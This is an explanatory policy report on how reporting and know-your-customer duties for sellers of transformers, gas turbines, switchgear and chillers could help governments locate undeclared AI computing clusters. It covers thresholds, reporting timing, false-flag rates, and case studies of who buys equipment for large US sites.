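# Supplier reporting and know-your-customer duties for heavy electrical equipment in AI governance

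## What suppliers would report and why it has been proposed

Supplier reporting requires the makers or sellers of equipment to tell a public authority about certain orders, deliveries or resales. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), this means the heavy equipment that large computing sites run on: transformers, gas turbines, generators, high-voltage switchgear and cooling machinery. The purpose would be to help governments find undeclared AI clusters (large groups of linked AI chips). A related duty, know-your-customer (KYC), is familiar from banking and requires sellers to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what the goods are for, and to keep records.

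The case for such duties rests on the argument, made by Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that computing power is a particularly effective point of intervention compared with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Most proposals that build on this view concentrate on chips, but chip records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Anyone who gathered a large share of those chips in one place would need to power and cool them.

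### How electricity reaches a cluster and how heat leaves it

Electricity usually arrives at a large computing site over high-voltage lines, because high voltage wastes less energy. At the edge of the site, a substation transformer lowers the voltage to a level that the site can distribute. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), an early survey of the industry, notes that large data centres have entire substations for this. Switchgear, an assembly of breakers and switches, connects and disconnects circuits and cuts off a faulty one before the fault can spread. Some sites generate their own power, either alongside the grid or in place of it, using gas turbines that burn gas to spin electrical generators. When the supply fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes until diesel backup generators take over.

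Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Pilz and Heim estimated that 70 to 90 percent of a data centre's power goes to the computing hardware and 10 to 30 percent to the cooling system. Air or water carries heat from the server racks to equipment that gets rid of it. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, cools the returning air or water and passes the heat to the outside. A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporating water, so it needs a constant supply.

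The equipment a site buys depends on its size. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts (MW), according to Koopmanschap and Barten; at 1 MW, vendors' standard designs use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. "Heavy electrical equipment" means large transformers, gas turbines, generators and high-voltage switchgear. "Power and cooling equipment" also includes chillers and cooling towers.

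The power rating of this equipment gives a rough idea of how much computing it can support. Pilz and Heim used the example of Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 20 MW, the typical size of a new data centre in 2023, could run about 16,000 of the chips. They called this a simplified estimate, and it leaves out cooling. If a fifth of the power goes to cooling, the figure drops to about 12,500. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so two transformers with the same rating, bought a few years apart, can support quite different amounts of computing. An authority would learn an upper limit in megawatts from an order, but it would have to guess which chips the equipment would power.

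### What a supplier knows

A manufacturer's order book records the type of equipment, its rating, the number of units, the buyer, the delivery address and the delivery date. A reporting duty would require the manufacturer to send some or all of that to an authority, perhaps with a statement of end use, meaning what the equipment will be used for.

The buyer of record (the company named on the purchase contract) may not be the compute end user (the organisation whose AI workloads will run at the site). Suppose a property company orders four large transformers for a site and leases the site to a cloud provider, which rents the chips to an AI developer. The transformer maker deals with the property company and may never hear of the developer, which is the end user. A KYC duty would require the maker to ask who the end user is, much as some proposals would require cloud companies to check who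 rents their chips.

### The argument, and where it is weak

The reasoning is that chips need power, power on this scale requires large equipment, few companies make that equipment, and those companies know what they have sold and where it went.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for the biggest clusters. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that smugglers can move chips and buyers can stockpile them, but a site of several hundred megawatts stays where it is and needs land, cooling, transformers, substations and usually several permits. The reasoning fails early for small clusters, because no plausible reporting duty would pick up the equipment some of them use. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip) that fits in a 12-metre container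 and sheds its heat through units much like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

The claim that few companies make this equipment is true for some of it and doubtful for the rest. Chip production is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. No part of the power sector is as concentrated, although three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines. More companies, spread across several continents, make large transformers, and diesel generators and chillers are common industrial products. The forum post, which generally favors using the energy system for AI safety, acknowledges that energy is less concentrated than chips.

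The least doubtful step in the argument is that manufacturers know their orders. They typically build large transformers and turbines to order, with a specification, a contract and a delivery site, and buyers place those orders well before a site opens. An authority could therefore learn of a project during construction. The sums are also large enough to be traceable. Pilz and Heim put the supporting infrastructure of a 20 MW data centre at $100 million to $200 million, excluding computing hardware. *Beyond compute*, by the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts about $720 billion of spending on power and cooling equipment for AI through 2030, with $500 billion for power and $220 billion for cooling.

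The argument's main weakness is that almost nothing on the list is specific to AI. Grid companies and factories routinely buy transformers and switchgear. Koopmanschap and Barten find air-cooled chillers of the relevant size on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices, and they cite US survey data showing that 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A large, steady electrical load does not identify an AI cluster either, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Data centres are also mostly used for other things, and in 2023 Pilz and Heim thought that only a small fraction of the large ones housed considerable AI clusters.

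A report of a transformer sale would thus reveal little by itself, but it could become useful when compared with other records. If a manufacturer delivers equipment for 100 MW to an address where no utility, factory or declared data centre accounts for it, there is reason to ask questions. This check requires a good record of legitimate sites and a true delivery address.

### Who has proposed what

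Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement of the idea, in a two-sentence entry in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They studied how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They identify six "layers" of verification, each of which they think could be sufficient on its own if states implemented it fully: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They list "information from data center suppliers" among 15 supplementary mechanisms. They say that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden AI data centres, because data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips.

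Baker and colleagues give reasons for the lower rank that cover all 15 mechanisms as a group. They thought each was either highly limited in scope, meaning it could not complete any verification task, or clearly open to circumvention even if states implemented it well. They do not specify which reason applies to supplier information, but both plausibly do. An equipment order does not show what a declared cluster is computing, and a buyer with a credible cover story can order a transformer like anyone else.

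Baker and colleagues also argue that weak mechanisms can be useful because efforts to evade them can trigger stronger ones. Their example is a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, and hiring one brings in more people who might talk. Supplier reporting could have a similar effect. A buyer who avoids the usual manufacturers, or works through a chain of intermediaries, has to trust more people with part of the secret, and Baker and colleagues list staff at supplier companies among the possible whistleblowers. This may be the best case for supplier reporting, though it depends on having whistleblower programmes or intelligence services ready to receive the information. Their entry on suppliers covers information that suppliers publish or disclose, but it falls short of a legal duty because it sets no threshold for reporting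 and no rule about checking customers.

Earlier work came close to supplier reporting from other directions. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, set out ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, three of which resemble it:

- **Customs data.** Governments would look through import and export records for unexplained movements of critical hardware, such as a surge of chips into a region far beyond the needs of its declared facilities. The precedent is Blue Lantern, the US State Department's programme of checks on the end use of exported defence goods. A state could evade the method by making chips at home or using older ones.
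- **Financial intelligence.** Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, much as they already file suspicious activity reports with the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Shell companies are the obvious countermeasure.
- **Energy monitoring.** A government would obtain grid data by espionage, or measure grid activity with its own devices, and estimate the computing at a site from its electricity use. An evader could put the data centre inside a power plant.

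These schemes get their information from customs services, banks and the grid, and none requires transformer makers to report anything. A supplier duty would add information about domestic sales and about orders placed before any power is drawn. It would share the weakness that Wasil and colleagues identify in financial intelligence, since a shell company can sign a purchase contract as easily as it can open a bank account.

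Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data centre operators register their sites with a central regulator, including sites without AI chips that someone could later convert. One possible threshold, 1 MW or about 1,000 H100s, would cover thousands to tens of thousands of sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, Scher and Thiergart also propose using financial intelligence and monitoring power consumption. However, they doubt that looking for secret data centres is the best use of effort. They would rather track chips, because covert sites may be hard to detect, chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and the chip supply chain is narrow. Developers can also spread one training run over many smaller sites, none of which would need conspicuous equipment. For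 all these reasons, supplier reports may be less useful too.

The idea has not become much more prominent since. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison includes work by Wasil, by Scher and Thiergart, and by Baker, but its tables have no row for reports by equipment makers or for export controls on power and cooling equipment. It mentions sales records only briefly, as one of several sources for locating facilities.

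Some related proposals sound similar but have other targets. The forum post would require operators applying for a large grid connection to disclose their major customers and the kind of AI work they plan. *From Chips to Grids*, by the think tank interface, recommends separate reporting tracks for large AI clusters in European Union rules. Both proposals concern the sites. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), does look at components, and urges governments to map the key data centre parts that now come from China. The reason it gives is the risk of sabotage and dependence on a rival, but the mapping would also teach governments a good deal about who sells what.

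### Three ways to use the information

The simplest arrangement is a domestic law requiring makers and sellers to report orders above some size to a national regulator. The law could also apply to importers, so that it covered foreign equipment. It would cover sales inside the country, including those to sites that customs officers never see, and would create a record without necessarily giving anyone the power to stop a delivery. The European Union already places a comparable duty on operators. According to the forum post, owners or operators of data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing power report their energy and water use every year to a common database. A regulator could check such declarations against suppliers' reports.

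Export licensing lets a government block a sale abroad by refusing a licence. A licence is required for listed items, which appear with technical specifications on the government's export control list. A catch-all control extends the requirement to unlisted goods because of their end use or end user, for instance when an exporter knows that an ordinary generator will go to a weapons plant. Exporters must describe the buyer and the purpose when they apply, so the government also collects information about exports, though not about domestic sales. A catch-all control depends on how well the exporter knows its customer, which is why KYC duties and export controls tend to go together.

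Under an international agreement, states would share their manufacturers' reports with each other or with a joint body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around the United States and China, illustrates how a lead might then be handled. A central division would collect intelligence from the parties. Given credible information, an executive council could agree by consensus to a challenge inspection, and the host state would have 24 hours to grant access. The draft would protect suppliers, among others, as whistleblowers and void any confidentiality clause that would prevent them from reporting. Its supply-chain records cover chip sales, so a government that wanted transformer orders included would have to negotiate for that. It would also have to sift the orders before requesting inspections, because the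 draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory.

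## How a reporting duty would work, from order to report

Baker and colleagues name suppliers as a source of information but do not describe how an authority would collect it. A detailed procedure exists for companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government place a KYC duty on these companies for their largest customers. A transformer maker could follow most of the same steps, but not those that depend on watching a customer over time.

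### The cloud template

Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers who use a great deal of computing. They measure use in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and suggest a starting threshold of roughly the total needed to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can add up a customer's operations without looking at its data or code. A provider might set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and would cut off any customer who reached it without completing the checks.

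The provider would first check the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would then identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it, and compare the answers with government registries. It would also ask in general terms what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. Afterwards it would watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose.

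Providers would report to the government only those customers who match a "high-risk" profile, for example because they appear on a sanctions list, cannot explain their funding or want far more computing than leading models need. For other customers above the threshold, providers would keep records of what they supplied or refused, and officials could carry out spot checks. Baker and colleagues' idea implies that supplier reporting would be broader, because an authority looking for unexplained sites also needs to know about ordinary orders.

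### The same steps for a transformer

When the property company from the earlier example orders four large transformers for a site it will lease to a cloud provider, the maker first compares the order with a threshold in the law. This is easier than checking cloud usage against a threshold, because cloud usage builds up over months, while the contract states the size and number of transformers from the start. A buyer could still stay below the threshold by splitting the order among several makers.

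The identity and ownership check needs little change. Egan and Heim point out that companies already have the necessary documents because their banks ask for them, and that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. Both points apply to heavy electrical equipment. The check becomes harder when a contractor or other intermediary signs the contract.

The property company would then give the maker an end-use statement with the address, the expected electrical load, the type of facility and the name of the future operator. The maker can check part of this against the technical specification. For example, an order for 200 MW of capacity does not fit a site described as a warehouse. But the maker cannot check whether a data centre will run AI or host websites. If the property company has not yet found a tenant, it may not know either, so the law would need to require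 it to update the statement when it signs a lease.

Staff would then review the order for red flags, as chip exporters are already expected to do under US guidance. Some of the red flags on Egan and Heim's list, such as unclear funding and links to sanctioned companies, would also apply to transformer orders. Unusually large requests would not be a useful red flag, because electricity companies place very large orders all the time. Egan and Heim also expected the threshold to be easy to apply to cloud customers, because most would be far below it and a few well above it. Transformer buyers have no such gap, so a threshold would be harder to apply to them.

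The maker would file the report and keep its records, including those of orders it turned down. Audits may work better here than they would for cloud providers. Egan and Heim worried that a new regulator would know much less than the cloud providers and might not notice when one failed to do its checks. An inspector with a list of delivered transformers can visit the addresses and see whether the transformers are there.

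After delivery, an equipment maker could do less for a regulator than a cloud company could. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four things that cloud companies could do: secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules by withdrawing access. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough for a provider to recognise a large training run. A transformer maker could keep records and verify identities, but it could not see the workload, and it could enforce a rule only by refusing to deliver. Egan and Heim similarly preferred cloud controls to chip export controls because a government can stop cloud access at any time but cannot recall an exported chip.

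### A working model from drug control

The United States already has a reporting duty of this kind for pill-making machines. People who make counterfeit pills need tablet presses, and legitimate drug and supplement companies buy the same presses, so sellers must report every sale of a tableting or capsule-filling machine to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

The DEA's *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer* (2026) describes the procedure for regulated machines. The seller must identify the buyer, and the buyer must prove its identity. For a domestic sale, the seller tells the local DEA office orally and files a form within 15 days after shipping the machine. Importers and exporters file at least 15 days before the machine reaches the port. An importer reports again within 30 days after receiving the machine, and must file a separate report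 if it resells it. The resale rule would matter for transformers and generators, which often pass through dealers.

Sellers must keep each record for two years, according to the DEA's *Reports for Regulated Machines*. The law, as published on the US government's govinfo site, lets the Attorney General inspect and copy them. Two years would be too short for power equipment. If a buyer reserved a turbine in 2026 for delivery in 2031, and the two years ran from the reservation, the seller could discard the record before the factory had built the turbine.

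For controlled drugs, the DEA uses a second method that relies on the seller's judgement. Distributors must report "suspicious" orders, such as those that are unusually large or frequent or that depart from a customer's normal pattern. The DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) explains that the law sets no quantity above which an order counts as suspicious. Each company designs its own system for spotting suspicious orders.

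This second method has a poor early record, and much of the fault lay with the government. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in 2019 that the DEA's database of suspicious orders held reports from only 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Most companies sent their reports to local DEA offices, which never uploaded them. *Drug Control* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the DEA did little to search its wider sales data for suspicious patterns unless someone asked. It could, for instance, have compared orders in one area with those nearby. The DEA introduced new analysis tools in 2021, and GAO now lists the report's recommendations as implemented.

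Since then the number of reports has grown a great deal. Dorsey (2025), in *DEA Reporting Requirements, Reporting Tools, & Drug Trends*, gives quarterly figures that go from 42,898 reports by 110 companies in early 2020 to 189,842 by 127 companies in late 2024, or from about 390 per company to about 1,500. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but companies also have a strong reason to report anything doubtful. In a decision published in the Federal Register (2023), the DEA found that a distributor accused of failing to report thousands of unusually large opioid orders had not shown that it should keep its registrations. Banks, too, responded to penalties. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duty until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

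The pill-press rule is the better model for transformers and turbines. It applies to every machine, so sellers do not have to guess what a regulator would find suspicious, and the regulator gets a complete list to compare with other records. Large transformers sell in far smaller numbers than drugs, which should keep the list manageable. Sellers could note any suspicions in an extra field on the form. Either way, from the first day the authority would need a central database and staff to analyse it.

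### When the report should arrive

A pill press can go into use soon after it arrives, so reporting the sale at shipment makes sense. Large power equipment takes years to get from order to use, and the law could require a report at any of four stages: when the buyer reserves a production slot, places a firm order, receives the shipment, or commissions the equipment (tests it and puts it into service).

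The slot reservation gives by far the most warning. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, so an authority could hear of some projects about five years before delivery. Jaffe (2026) reports that the company shipped 3 gigawatts (GW) of turbines in its latest quarter while signing orders and reservations for 20 GW. A regulator that received reports only at shipment would have learned that quarter of the 3 GW shipped, but not of the 20 GW ordered or reserved.

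Reservations are also the least reliable stage. A developer may reserve a turbine before it has land, a grid connection or a tenant, and two developers competing for the same tenant may each reserve one. GE Vernova's total of 116 GW combines reservations with firm orders, so it doesn't show how many reservations will lapse. If sellers did not have to report cancellations, the register would accumulate sites that nobody was going to build.

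When a buyer places a firm order, it has committed money, and the contract normally fixes the specification and destination. Fewer projects fall through after this point, and there is still time to ask questions before construction is far along. A shipment report confirms that the equipment exists and has left for a particular address. Commissioning is the best evidence that the equipment has been installed there, but by then the site may be almost ready to run. A maker that sold through a dealer also may not know that the equipment has been commissioned.

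A sensible rule would require the full identity check and report when the buyer places a firm order, followed by short notices of shipment, commissioning or cancellation. Gas turbines have the longest wait, so the seller could also give a brief notice when the buyer reserves one. The DEA's import procedure similarly requires one report before a machine arrives and another after the importer receives it.

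### Choosing a threshold

The threshold has to be something a seller can read off an order, so it must refer to equipment rather than chips. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for a large cluster shows how to convert one into the other. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which measure the total electrical load a unit can carry, including a part that does no useful work. The ratio of useful power to total load is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.95:

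130 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 137 MVA

The site needs three 60 MVA transformers, and a careful owner would buy a fourth as a spare. The 130 MW covers only the servers. If cooling takes a fifth of the site's total power, the site needs about 163 MW, or 171 MVA, which three transformers can still supply.

The table repeats the calculation for a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart put at about 6 MW, and for a campus that draws 1 GW in total. The unit sizes are round figures chosen for illustration, and the counts leave out spares. Chiller sizes refer to the heat each machine removes, and the turbine figures apply only if the site generates all its own power.

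| Site | Transformers | Gas turbines | Chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s (about 7.5 MW with cooling) | 1 of 10 MVA | 1 of 10 MW | 1 of 7 MW, or 4 of 1.5 MW |
| 100,000 H100s (about 163 MW with cooling) | 3 of 60 MVA | 4 of 50 MW, or 1 of 400 MW | 19 of 7 MW, or 87 of 1.5 MW |
| 1 GW campus | 18 of 60 MVA, or 6 of 200 MVA | 20 of 50 MW, or 3 of 400 MW | 115 of 7 MW, or 534 of 1.5 MW |

A duty to report every transformer of 50 MVA or more would catch the 100,000-chip site and the campus, as long as they used the units in the table. It would miss the 5,000-chip cluster unless the threshold were lowered to 10 MVA. A 100 MVA threshold would miss the 100,000-chip site, and also the campus if its designers chose 60 MVA units. The campus draws six times as much power as the 100,000-chip site, but a per-unit threshold ignores how many units the buyer orders. The law would therefore also need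 a reporting threshold for total capacity per site, such as 100 MVA across all orders in a year.

Turbines raise the same problem. If the threshold were 100 MW per unit, a developer could power the whole campus with 50 MW turbines and never appear in a report. A 50 MW threshold would cover both large sites, but it would miss a site that takes all its power from the grid and so buys no turbines. Chillers are even harder to cover, because a threshold of 5 MW of cooling would include the larger units in the table but miss every 1.5 MW one. Some sites also need few chillers. Pilz and Heim explain that data centres in colder climates can get rid of much of their heat by exposing the cooling air or water to cold outside air. Chiller reports would be most useful for cross-checking an address already named in a transformer or turbine report.

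Spare equipment makes it difficult to estimate a site's usable power supply from an order. Some data centres install a complete duplicate of their power system, which the industry calls 2N, as Pilz and Heim note. An order for six 60 MVA transformers could therefore mean about 170 MW of usable supply with full backup, or about 340 MW with none. The end-use statement should list the expected load separately from the capacity of the equipment.

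Any fixed threshold would also miss more computing over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the performance of AI chips per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, or about fourfold in three years. To keep catching the same amount of computing, a 60 MVA threshold would have to fall to about 15 MVA after three years. Training methods improve even faster, by an estimated threefold a year, which reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of their cloud threshold for this reason. With a lower threshold, a cloud company would have to check some more AI customers, but a transformer maker would have to report more and more sales to factories, hospitals and housing developments.

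A government with good satellite coverage would have particular reason to set a low reporting threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run split across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, which satellites might therefore miss. They think a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than training in one place. The state would need twenty 10 MVA transformers at twenty addresses instead of three 60 MVA transformers at one, and the smaller orders would be mixed in with many ordinary sales.

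### How often a flag would be right

The authority would have to choose which reports to investigate. Suppose it used a filter that combined the type of buyer, the size of the order and the stated purpose. For illustration, assume the filter flags 90 percent of the orders the authority is looking for (the targets) and mistakenly flags 10 percent of all others.

Suppose first that the targets are all orders for AI data centres, and that these make up 20 percent of reports. Of 10,000 reported orders, 2,000 are then targets. The filter flags 1,800 of these and 800 of the other 8,000, so 1,800 of its 2,600 flags (69 percent) are correct.

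Now let the targets be orders for hidden AI sites, and suppose there is one in every 1,000 reports. Among 10,000 orders there are 10 targets, and the filter flags 9. It also flags 999 of the other 9,990. Only 9 of the 1,008 flags are right, or about 0.9 percent. The filter is exactly as accurate as before, but the targets are so rare that mistakes about ordinary orders swamp them. In general:

share of flags that are right = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

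Here *h* is the share of targets the filter flags, *p* is the share of orders that are targets, and *f* is the share of non-targets it flags. For half the flags to be right in the second case, the filter could flag only about 1 in 1,100 non-targets, instead of 1 in 10.

Further checks would help if they used different information. Suppose the authority ran the 1,008 flagged orders through a second filter that was just as accurate and whose errors were independent of the first's. About 108 orders would remain, including 8 targets. A third such filter would leave about 17 orders, including 7 targets. In practice the errors would overlap, because a new factory in a remote place might look odd in every set of records. Each filter would also screen out some of the targets.

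The 90 percent figure is probably too generous for hidden sites. An ordinary AI company has little reason to disguise a transformer order, but someone building a secret cluster would learn the filter's criteria and place orders that resembled those of a factory or a conventional data centre. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, so there would be many to imitate.

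A reporting duty is therefore much better suited to mapping AI construction than to finding a rare hidden site. When mapping, an authority can tolerate a filter that is wrong about a third of the time, because it can correct most errors by asking the buyer. It can also miss a tenth of the sites and still learn roughly how much capacity companies are building, and where. In a search for a hidden site, the missed tenth could include that site, and asking the buyer would warn the people the authority is trying to catch.

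## Who the supplier's customer is

A supplier can report only what it knows about its customer, and at large AI sites the buyer of record is often not the end user of the compute, mostly for ordinary reasons. Utilities build power plants, contractors buy equipment for their clients, developers order before they have tenants, and rental companies own machines and move them between sites.

The table shows who acquired gas turbines for three US sites. The Louisiana figures come from the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. The turbine figures for the other two sites come from *Dark Gigawatts*, Occam Edge's analysis of permit records.

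| Site | Who bought, registered or owns the equipment | Equipment | Compute end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | Entergy Louisiana, a utility | 3 gas-fired units, 2,262 MW | Meta |
| Stargate campus, Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, a data centre developer | 10 gas turbines, about 360 MW | OpenAI, through Oracle |
| Colossus 2, Memphis area | Rental companies | 60 trailer-mounted gas turbines, 1,445 MW | xAI (part of SpaceX), possibly also Anthropic |

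### A utility buys the power plant

Meta's Hyperion campus will take its power from the grid, so the turbine maker's customer is Entergy. Glick (2025), an expert witness for the environmental group Sierra Club, worked out the dates from Entergy's own evidence in *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick*. Entergy accepted a bid for two units in November 2023, after a tender run by its Texas affiliate. Meta first approached Entergy in January 2024. Entergy paid to reserve the two units in August 2024 and a third in March 2025. According to Goldman (2025), in *Entergy's stock is surging after a $10 billion Meta deal*, Meta announced the campus in December 2024, which was 13 months after Entergy accepted the bid.

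In November 2023 the manufacturer could have reported only a sale to a utility, because there was no AI company to name. By August 2024 Entergy knew about Meta, but it could still have honestly left Meta out of an end-use statement, because it classes the units as resources for its whole system that will help supply all its customers. The delivery addresses would have been only a partial clue, because two of the units will stand next to the campus but the third will go to an existing Entergy site in the south of the state.

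Makers of substation transformers have the same difficulty. Meta pays for the substations at its site, but they are part of Entergy's building programme, and the public version of Glick's testimony redacts their cost and the size of Meta's load. Official records can also be vague about who the customer is. In a motion filed eight months after Meta's announcement, Entergy Louisiana (2025) still referred to "a significant data center customer". The generator list kept by FERC, the federal energy regulator, names the utility for each unit but has no column for the customer.

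### A contractor buys for the owner

Many plant owners hire an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor, which may sign the purchase contracts itself and so be the buyer of record. A turbine maker will normally still know the owner and the location, because it has to fit the machine to the site. Mitsubishi Power, for example, knows who owns a 1,215 MW plant in Texas because it belongs to the consortium that Entergy describes there: Sargent & Lundy does the engineering, TIC builds the plant, and Mitsubishi supplies two gas turbines.

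A switchgear or transformer maker that sells to the contractor is one more contract removed from the AI company, and may see only a project code name and a delivery address. The contractor can give the owner's name if asked, but this doesn't identify the AI company if the owner is a utility or a developer. The maker therefore learns the AI company's name at signing only if that company owns the plant or the contractor chooses to mention it.

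### A developer buys before it has a tenant

Developers that supply their own power often order turbines for several future sites at once. Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* (2026) describes an order of 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic for Crusoe's "portfolio" of AI data centres. Each turbine produces 42 MW, about 1.21 GW in total, and deliveries run from mid-2026 to 2028. Boom could therefore report the buyer and the capacity, but it might not be able to identify the sites and would be even less likely to be able to identify the tenants.

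An authority could also overestimate the capacity in the same order. Baker Hughes is supplying the generators that Boom's turbines will drive. If both manufacturers reported their sales and the authority added them up, it would count the same 1.21 GW twice.

At Abilene, the developer's name appeared in public records well before the AI company's. Occam Edge found that Crusoe registered twelve turbines in August 2024, five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, its data centre programme with Oracle and other partners. Crusoe may already have had a tenant in mind, but a manufacturer could not have learned this from the registration. In January 2025 Crusoe cut the number of turbines to ten and changed their ratings, so even the equipment was still uncertain. (A registration also does not prove who signed the purchase order, though the developer is the likeliest buyer.)

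Crusoe has another campus at Abilene for Microsoft, with 900 MW of its own generation. An authority that knew only that Crusoe had bought a turbine for Abilene could not tell which campus it was for.

### A power company rents turbines to the site

A manufacturer knows least about who uses its turbines when the site rents them. It may have sold them years earlier to a rental company, which could not have known where they would all end up. The 60 rented turbines that power Colossus 2 come from three manufacturers and include four vintages of one General Electric model. The same model has supplied emergency power in Puerto Rico. A report filed when such a turbine was new would have listed the turbine's purpose as "rental fleet", and the manufacturer's sales records would not have included the AI company's name.

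Air permits were a poor substitute here because Mississippi exempts portable units that spend less than 12 months on a site. In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.24 GW. Eighteen of the rented machines had arrived in August 2025, before anyone applied for that permit, and 33 more came after the state issued it. The permit therefore described the plant that SpaceX was building, not the larger and quite different rented fleet that was generating power.

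Even the company renting out the turbines may not know everyone who uses their power. Occam Edge reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity on roughly 325,000 chips at Colossus and Colossus 2. Public records do not show which of those chips the rented turbines power. A rental contract that names xAI or SpaceX would correctly identify the site's operator but omit Anthropic, which may be running workloads there.

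### Why companies keep the user's name out of the paperwork

**Project companies** keep one site's debts and contracts separate from the rest of a business, which makes it easier to attract lenders and outside investors. Entergy's electricity contract for Hyperion is with Laidley LLC, which was a Meta subsidiary when regulators reviewed the project. Meta changed Laidley's ownership in October 2025. Miller (2026) explains in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* that the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80 percent stake and Meta kept 20 percent. Laidley's new parent is a joint venture called Beignet Investor, which borrowed $27 billion for the project. Meta now rents the data centre under four-year leases. Laidley is still the customer on the electricity contract, so anyone who checked only that name would have missed the change.

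Non-disclosure agreements protect companies while they negotiate. Landowners may charge a known buyer more, and rivals can learn where it plans to expand. Utilities also have a reason to keep names confidential, because they don't want to lose prospective customers. MarketBeat's *Entergy Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records Entergy telling investors about a new electricity contract with a Mississippi customer it did not name.

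Buyers can reserve manufacturing slots before the equipment's user is known. Entergy (2025) announced that it had added 4.5 GW to its turbine agreement, and linked this to potential data centre customers. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of the investor call, the total was more than 19 GW, of which the company had accounted for 11 GW. That appears to leave about 8 GW of equipment with no settled use. Five months later, Meta agreed to pay for seven more plants, bringing the total to ten (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). A manufacturer reporting slots in 2025 could not have said which of them, if any, would go to Meta.

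A missing end user is a poor red flag for wrongdoing, because so many legitimate orders would lack one too.

### Passing the question down the contract chain

One remedy is for the manufacturer's contract to require an end-use statement from the buyer, who would have to obtain one from its own client, and so on until someone names the company whose workloads will run at the site. Each company could send its statement directly to the authority, marked with the manufacturer's order number, so that the manufacturer would not need to learn its customer's confidential information.

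This would work well for EPC contractors, who know their clients. It would also work well for rental companies if the law treated each new placement of a turbine as a new transaction. Utilities would have to report more than whether the equipment is for the grid. The form could require them to name any customer for whom they are mainly adding the capacity. Entergy would then have had to name Meta in August 2024, though not in November 2023.

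Most of the work would fall on the intermediaries, who would need new contract terms and staff to obtain the answers. Manufacturers might lose some sales to foreign competitors that ask fewer questions. The statements would be only as reliable as the least honest company in the chain, as Siemens found when a Russian state-owned customer misstated where the turbines were going.

### Checking who owns the buyer

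Beneficial-ownership checks are inexpensive, and they are most useful when a shell company buys the equipment directly. In Louisiana the buyer was Entergy, so a list of its owners would have revealed nothing about Meta.

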